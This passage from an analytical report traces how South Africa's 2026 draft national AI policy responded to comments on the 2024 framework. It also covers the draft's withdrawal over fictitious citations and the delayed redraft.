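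The department gave details of the public's comments on only one subject, privacy. It told Tredger that commenters had stressed a risk-based approach (stricter rules for riskier uses of data), secure data handling and a connection to three laws: the Cybercrimes Act, the Consumer Protection Act and the Electronic Communications and Transactions Act. All of this is in the 2026 draft, which lists the three Acts in the same order. This is the strongest evidence linking the comments to the draft, because the department credited these ideas to the public more than a year before it published the draft.

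Sondlo's talk also covered regulatory sandboxes, the export of intellectual property and the most capable AI models. All three are in the research section of the 2026 draft, though none was in the research pillar of the 2024 framework. Officials had evidently started rewriting by February 2025. They expected to send the text for official evaluation that April, but the draft did not appear in the Government Gazette until April 2026.

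By October 2025 the policy was waiting to go to Cabinet. The Daily Maverick's *SA’s draft AI policy drives ubuntu into the algorithm* reported that Sondlo told a government technology conference "we are not going to go for legislation at all with this policy". Each sector would instead choose from a menu of approaches. He described the policy as "an act of acknowledging that we don't know enough".

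This answered the complaint about vagueness more candidly than calling the framework a first step did. But despite the promise of no legislation, the draft mentions "potentially future AI legislation" and lists new laws for some sectors as an option. It also proposes an authority to audit AI systems, which would presumably need a law to give it power over private companies.

On 24 February 2026 the department briefed the portfolio committee, the MPs who oversee it. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Timeline for SA’s national AI policy revealed*, reported that deputy director-general Mlindi Mashologu said officials had studied the EU AI Act and the strategies of the Netherlands, Chile, Thailand, Norway and Rwanda for the 2024 framework. Critics had wanted this information 18 months earlier, in 2024. It also lends support to Martin van Staden's guess that the department had the EU law in mind.

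The MPs worried about the slow timetable, the lack of skills and the effect of AI on employment. They wanted a full assessment of the impact on jobs, and asked whether enough people would hear about the coming consultation. The officials' reported answers covered only some of this:

- **Timing.** Mashologu expected to finish the policy itself in the 2026/27 financial year, and the regulations and guidelines by 2027/28. He said the department would try to go faster.
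- **Jobs and skills.** Director-general Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani called job losses the "most inherent risk". Her remedy was digital skills training, which the department was working to expand with public vocational colleges.

Training may help some workers, but it does not show how many jobs are at risk or in which industries, as an impact assessment would.

### Who had commented

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wrote in the draft's explanatory note that it had based the draft on the 2024 framework, the 32 submissions, and consultations within government. The draft's reference list has 28 entries titled "Inputs to the South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework", each with a named author.

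Business was well represented among the contributors, who included the national associations for banking, insurance and investment, the mobile operators' GSM Association, Microsoft, Huawei, Kaspersky and Ernst & Young. The public bodies included the City of Cape Town, the state power company Eskom and the Information Regulator, which enforces POPIA. The Academy of Science of South Africa, the University of Pretoria's Centre for Child Law, the student IT Society at the University of the Western Cape and three people listed under their own names also contributed. The list includes no trade union or media freedom group.

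Mozilla and Research ICT Africa are also missing, although Mozilla said it had sent comments. At least four of the 32 submissions have no entry, and Mozilla's may be one of them. There could be five without an entry, because the trade department's entry is dated 2025 and may belong to the consultations within government.

Journalists later found fictitious sources in this list, so it needs some caution. The reported problem concerned academic journals, however, and the students had published an account of their own recommendations, so at least their entry is genuine. The list does not include what any contributor asked for.

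### The 2026 draft against the 2024 criticisms

The draft kept the framework's structure. At an earlier briefing to the portfolio committee, a senior official described a policy with 14 pillars, according to *South Africa to finalize national AI policy by 2027*. The published draft has six pillars divided into 14 "building blocks". Twelve of these correspond to the 2024 framework's twelve pillars, and the two new ones cover small businesses and international cooperation. Most of the changes are in the detail under each heading.

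| Criticism in 2024 | Provision in the 2026 draft | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No timetable | Three stages from 2025/26 to 2027/28 | Partly answered |
| No responsible institutions | Roles for seven existing bodies and plans for seven new ones | Answered |
| No funding | No amounts; the government would secure funds in the second year | Deferred |
| Few links to other policies | Links to POPIA, the data and cloud policy, and African Union and UNESCO documents | Answered |
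| No help for displaced workers | Reskilling and research on job losses | Partly answered |
| No new means of redress | An AI ombudsperson, notices to affected people and a compensation fund | Partly answered |

The first stage of the timetable was already out of date when the draft appeared in the Gazette. The department had planned to finalise the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, which ended on 31 March 2026, ten days before the draft was published. In February, Mashologu had already given MPs a later date. The third stage covers what Fasken's *South Africa publishes draft national artificial intelligence policy for public comment* (2026) described as all remaining policy interventions. Detailed timelines and targets would come later, in the strategies for each sector.

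The draft makes the science department responsible for funding AI research and the Technology Innovation Agency, a public funding body, responsible for supporting start-ups. The old research pillar did not name who would carry it out. The draft does, but it does not specify how much money is available.

Another problem is that the new bodies' roles overlap. The draft keeps the government's chosen model of several sector regulators but adds a central AI Regulatory Authority (elsewhere called a "Council") and an AI Ethics Board with enforcement duties. A bank that used AI to score loan applicants could have to answer to the Information Regulator, the financial regulators, the new authority and the board.

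**Funding.** The department listed possible grants, tax breaks and an AI Innovation Fund, but gave no cost for any of them. Designing the new institutions and finding the money are both scheduled for the second year, 2026/27. The draft's conclusion requires each sector to set measurable targets with a budget. The draft therefore left the question of cost, which the framework had not settled, to strategies that did not yet exist.

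The draft goes well beyond the framework on jobs. It proposes retraining in industries that AI disrupts, a "labour market transition strategy" and research on likely job losses in finance, agriculture, mining and logistics. It also calls for fair pay and psychological care for digital workers, including those with foreign employers. But it does not estimate how many people would need retraining, offers no income support while they train, and never mentions the Labour Relations Act.

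Under the draft, a person refused a loan by a bank's software would receive a plain-language notice and could take the case to the ombudsperson, but the draft does not specify whether the ombudsperson could overturn the decision. It also proposes minimum levels of competence for people who oversee high-stakes AI, which might make it harder for a bank to appoint a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends. The compensation fund would follow the model of the Road Accident Fund, which pays people injured in road accidents, but the department did not identify who would pay for it.

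The draft also matches several smaller requests. Mozilla asked for a commitment to open-source AI and attention to environmental harm, and the draft encourages open-source tools and calls for measures to limit data centres' use of electricity and water. Meintjes recommended independent audits, and the draft proposes independent certification of high-stakes systems, with public access to the audits.

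### Did the comments cause these changes?

The Research ICT Africa critics had asked for connectivity as a right, protection for digital workers and less exposure to foreign hardware suppliers. The draft has all three, including a plan to reduce dependence on the United States and China, but this does not prove that the criticism led to the provisions. Their organisation may have sent one of the submissions missing from the reference list, or officials may have read the published article. But the department also drew on a 2020 report by a presidential commission, other government departments and, judging by the reference list, 2025 recommendations from the National Advisory Council on Innovation. Any of these could have suggested the same ideas.

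One passage looks like a direct record of comments. On computing infrastructure, the draft recommends partnering with international cloud providers and using capacity abroad. It then gives "a contrary view", that relying on foreign infrastructure would put sensitive South African data at risk, and calls for investment at home. Officials had probably received both arguments and included both without choosing.

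The department treated the larger choice about regulation in much the same way. The draft gives the advantages and drawbacks of four approaches, which put ethics, flexibility, economic growth or international standards first. This is an improvement on the 2024 framework, which contained no options. But the department concluded that a combination of all four would be ideal, without explaining what happens when they conflict. Strict ethical checks at every stage of development, for example, would slow the rapid testing that the flexible approach is meant to allow.

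The department said it had deliberately used open-ended phrases such as "establish guidelines/standards" so that industry and other experts could help find suitable definitions, and it called the draft a "work-in-progress". This explanation is reasonable for technical terms but less convincing for funding and legal powers, because the department had already held one consultation and did not need expert definitions to estimate the cost of an ombudsperson's office.

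### Old criticisms of the new draft

Mozilla had wanted clear enforcement mechanisms in 2024, and the draft included many, but the question now was whether the government had the capacity to use them. The Daily Maverick had already warned in October 2025 of a tension between ambition and capacity in a government that was "still learning". It quoted a Microsoft executive, Ravi Bhat, who said that heavily regulated organisations with little experience of cloud computing could struggle to adopt AI. The draft made the worry about capacity more serious by proposing seven new bodies without a budget.

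Digital inclusion came up again in February, when the MPs raised it. The draft's response goes beyond network coverage. It describes internet access as a "fundamental socio-economic right", proposes monitoring whether price cuts on basic phones and tablets help low-income households, and plans Wi-Fi hotspots and AI community centres. Its support for adult learners relies partly on "internet resources", which would not help people who have never learned to use the internet. The community centres and mobile training units would suit them better, but would need funding.

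### The withdrawal

Debate about the content was brief. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that News24 found several academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious". Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April after an internal inquiry confirmed the fake citations. He said they were "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility, according to SAnews.

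The minister abandoned the draft in April, but the formal withdrawal took until June. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported Cabinet's approval on 5 June, and the withdrawal notice was published in the Gazette and took effect on 12 June, two days after the deadline for comments. The call for comments therefore formally ran its full term. It is not known what the department did with any comments it received.

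Answering questions from the portfolio committee in May, Malatsi admitted a "massive oversight" and said nobody had disclosed the use of AI in compiling the references, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral (2026). The department had suspended two officials pending an investigation. Malatsi also told MPs that much of the policy's content had not faced significant challenge. The lack of challenge is weak evidence of support, because readers had only 16 days with the draft before he withdrew it. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) described the account he gave in September as the clearest yet of what had gone wrong.

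### The redraft

The department appointed a seven-member panel to review the withdrawn draft, recommend what to revise or remove, and replace the faulty citations, according to *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). An internal team would help with drafting, and the department told MyBroadband that it should keep a "prominent role" in finishing the policy.

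We found no official statement on whether the 2024 submissions still count. The panel is revising the old draft, so ideas from the submissions should survive wherever it keeps the passages that contain them. But it can also remove those passages, and contributors would have no way to find out why.

The timetable has already slipped. In May, the department planned to send the new draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment by January 2027 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*). By September, Malatsi was promising a draft by March (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). On 29 October, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) gave March 2027 as the target for reaching Cabinet, with public comment only afterwards. Two days later, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027,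 Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) confirmed that the text will stay unpublished until Cabinet approves it for comment. It is unclear whether the drafting team met its 30 November deadline.

MPs have learned little more than the public. In late November the officials rewriting the policy told the portfolio committee they had no mandate to brief it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was then considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, the kind of law Sondlo had ruled out for this policy a year earlier.

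Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, who chairs the panel, has been more open. In *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair*, van Rooyen (2026) reported on 26 November that Rosman expects AI to cost "ridiculous numbers of jobs" but said the policy could not yet fully address the problem. Rosman discussed job losses and the redraft again in a TechCentral interview published on 4 December, *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (2026). The biggest gap that critics found in the 2024 framework may therefore remain partly open in the next draft.
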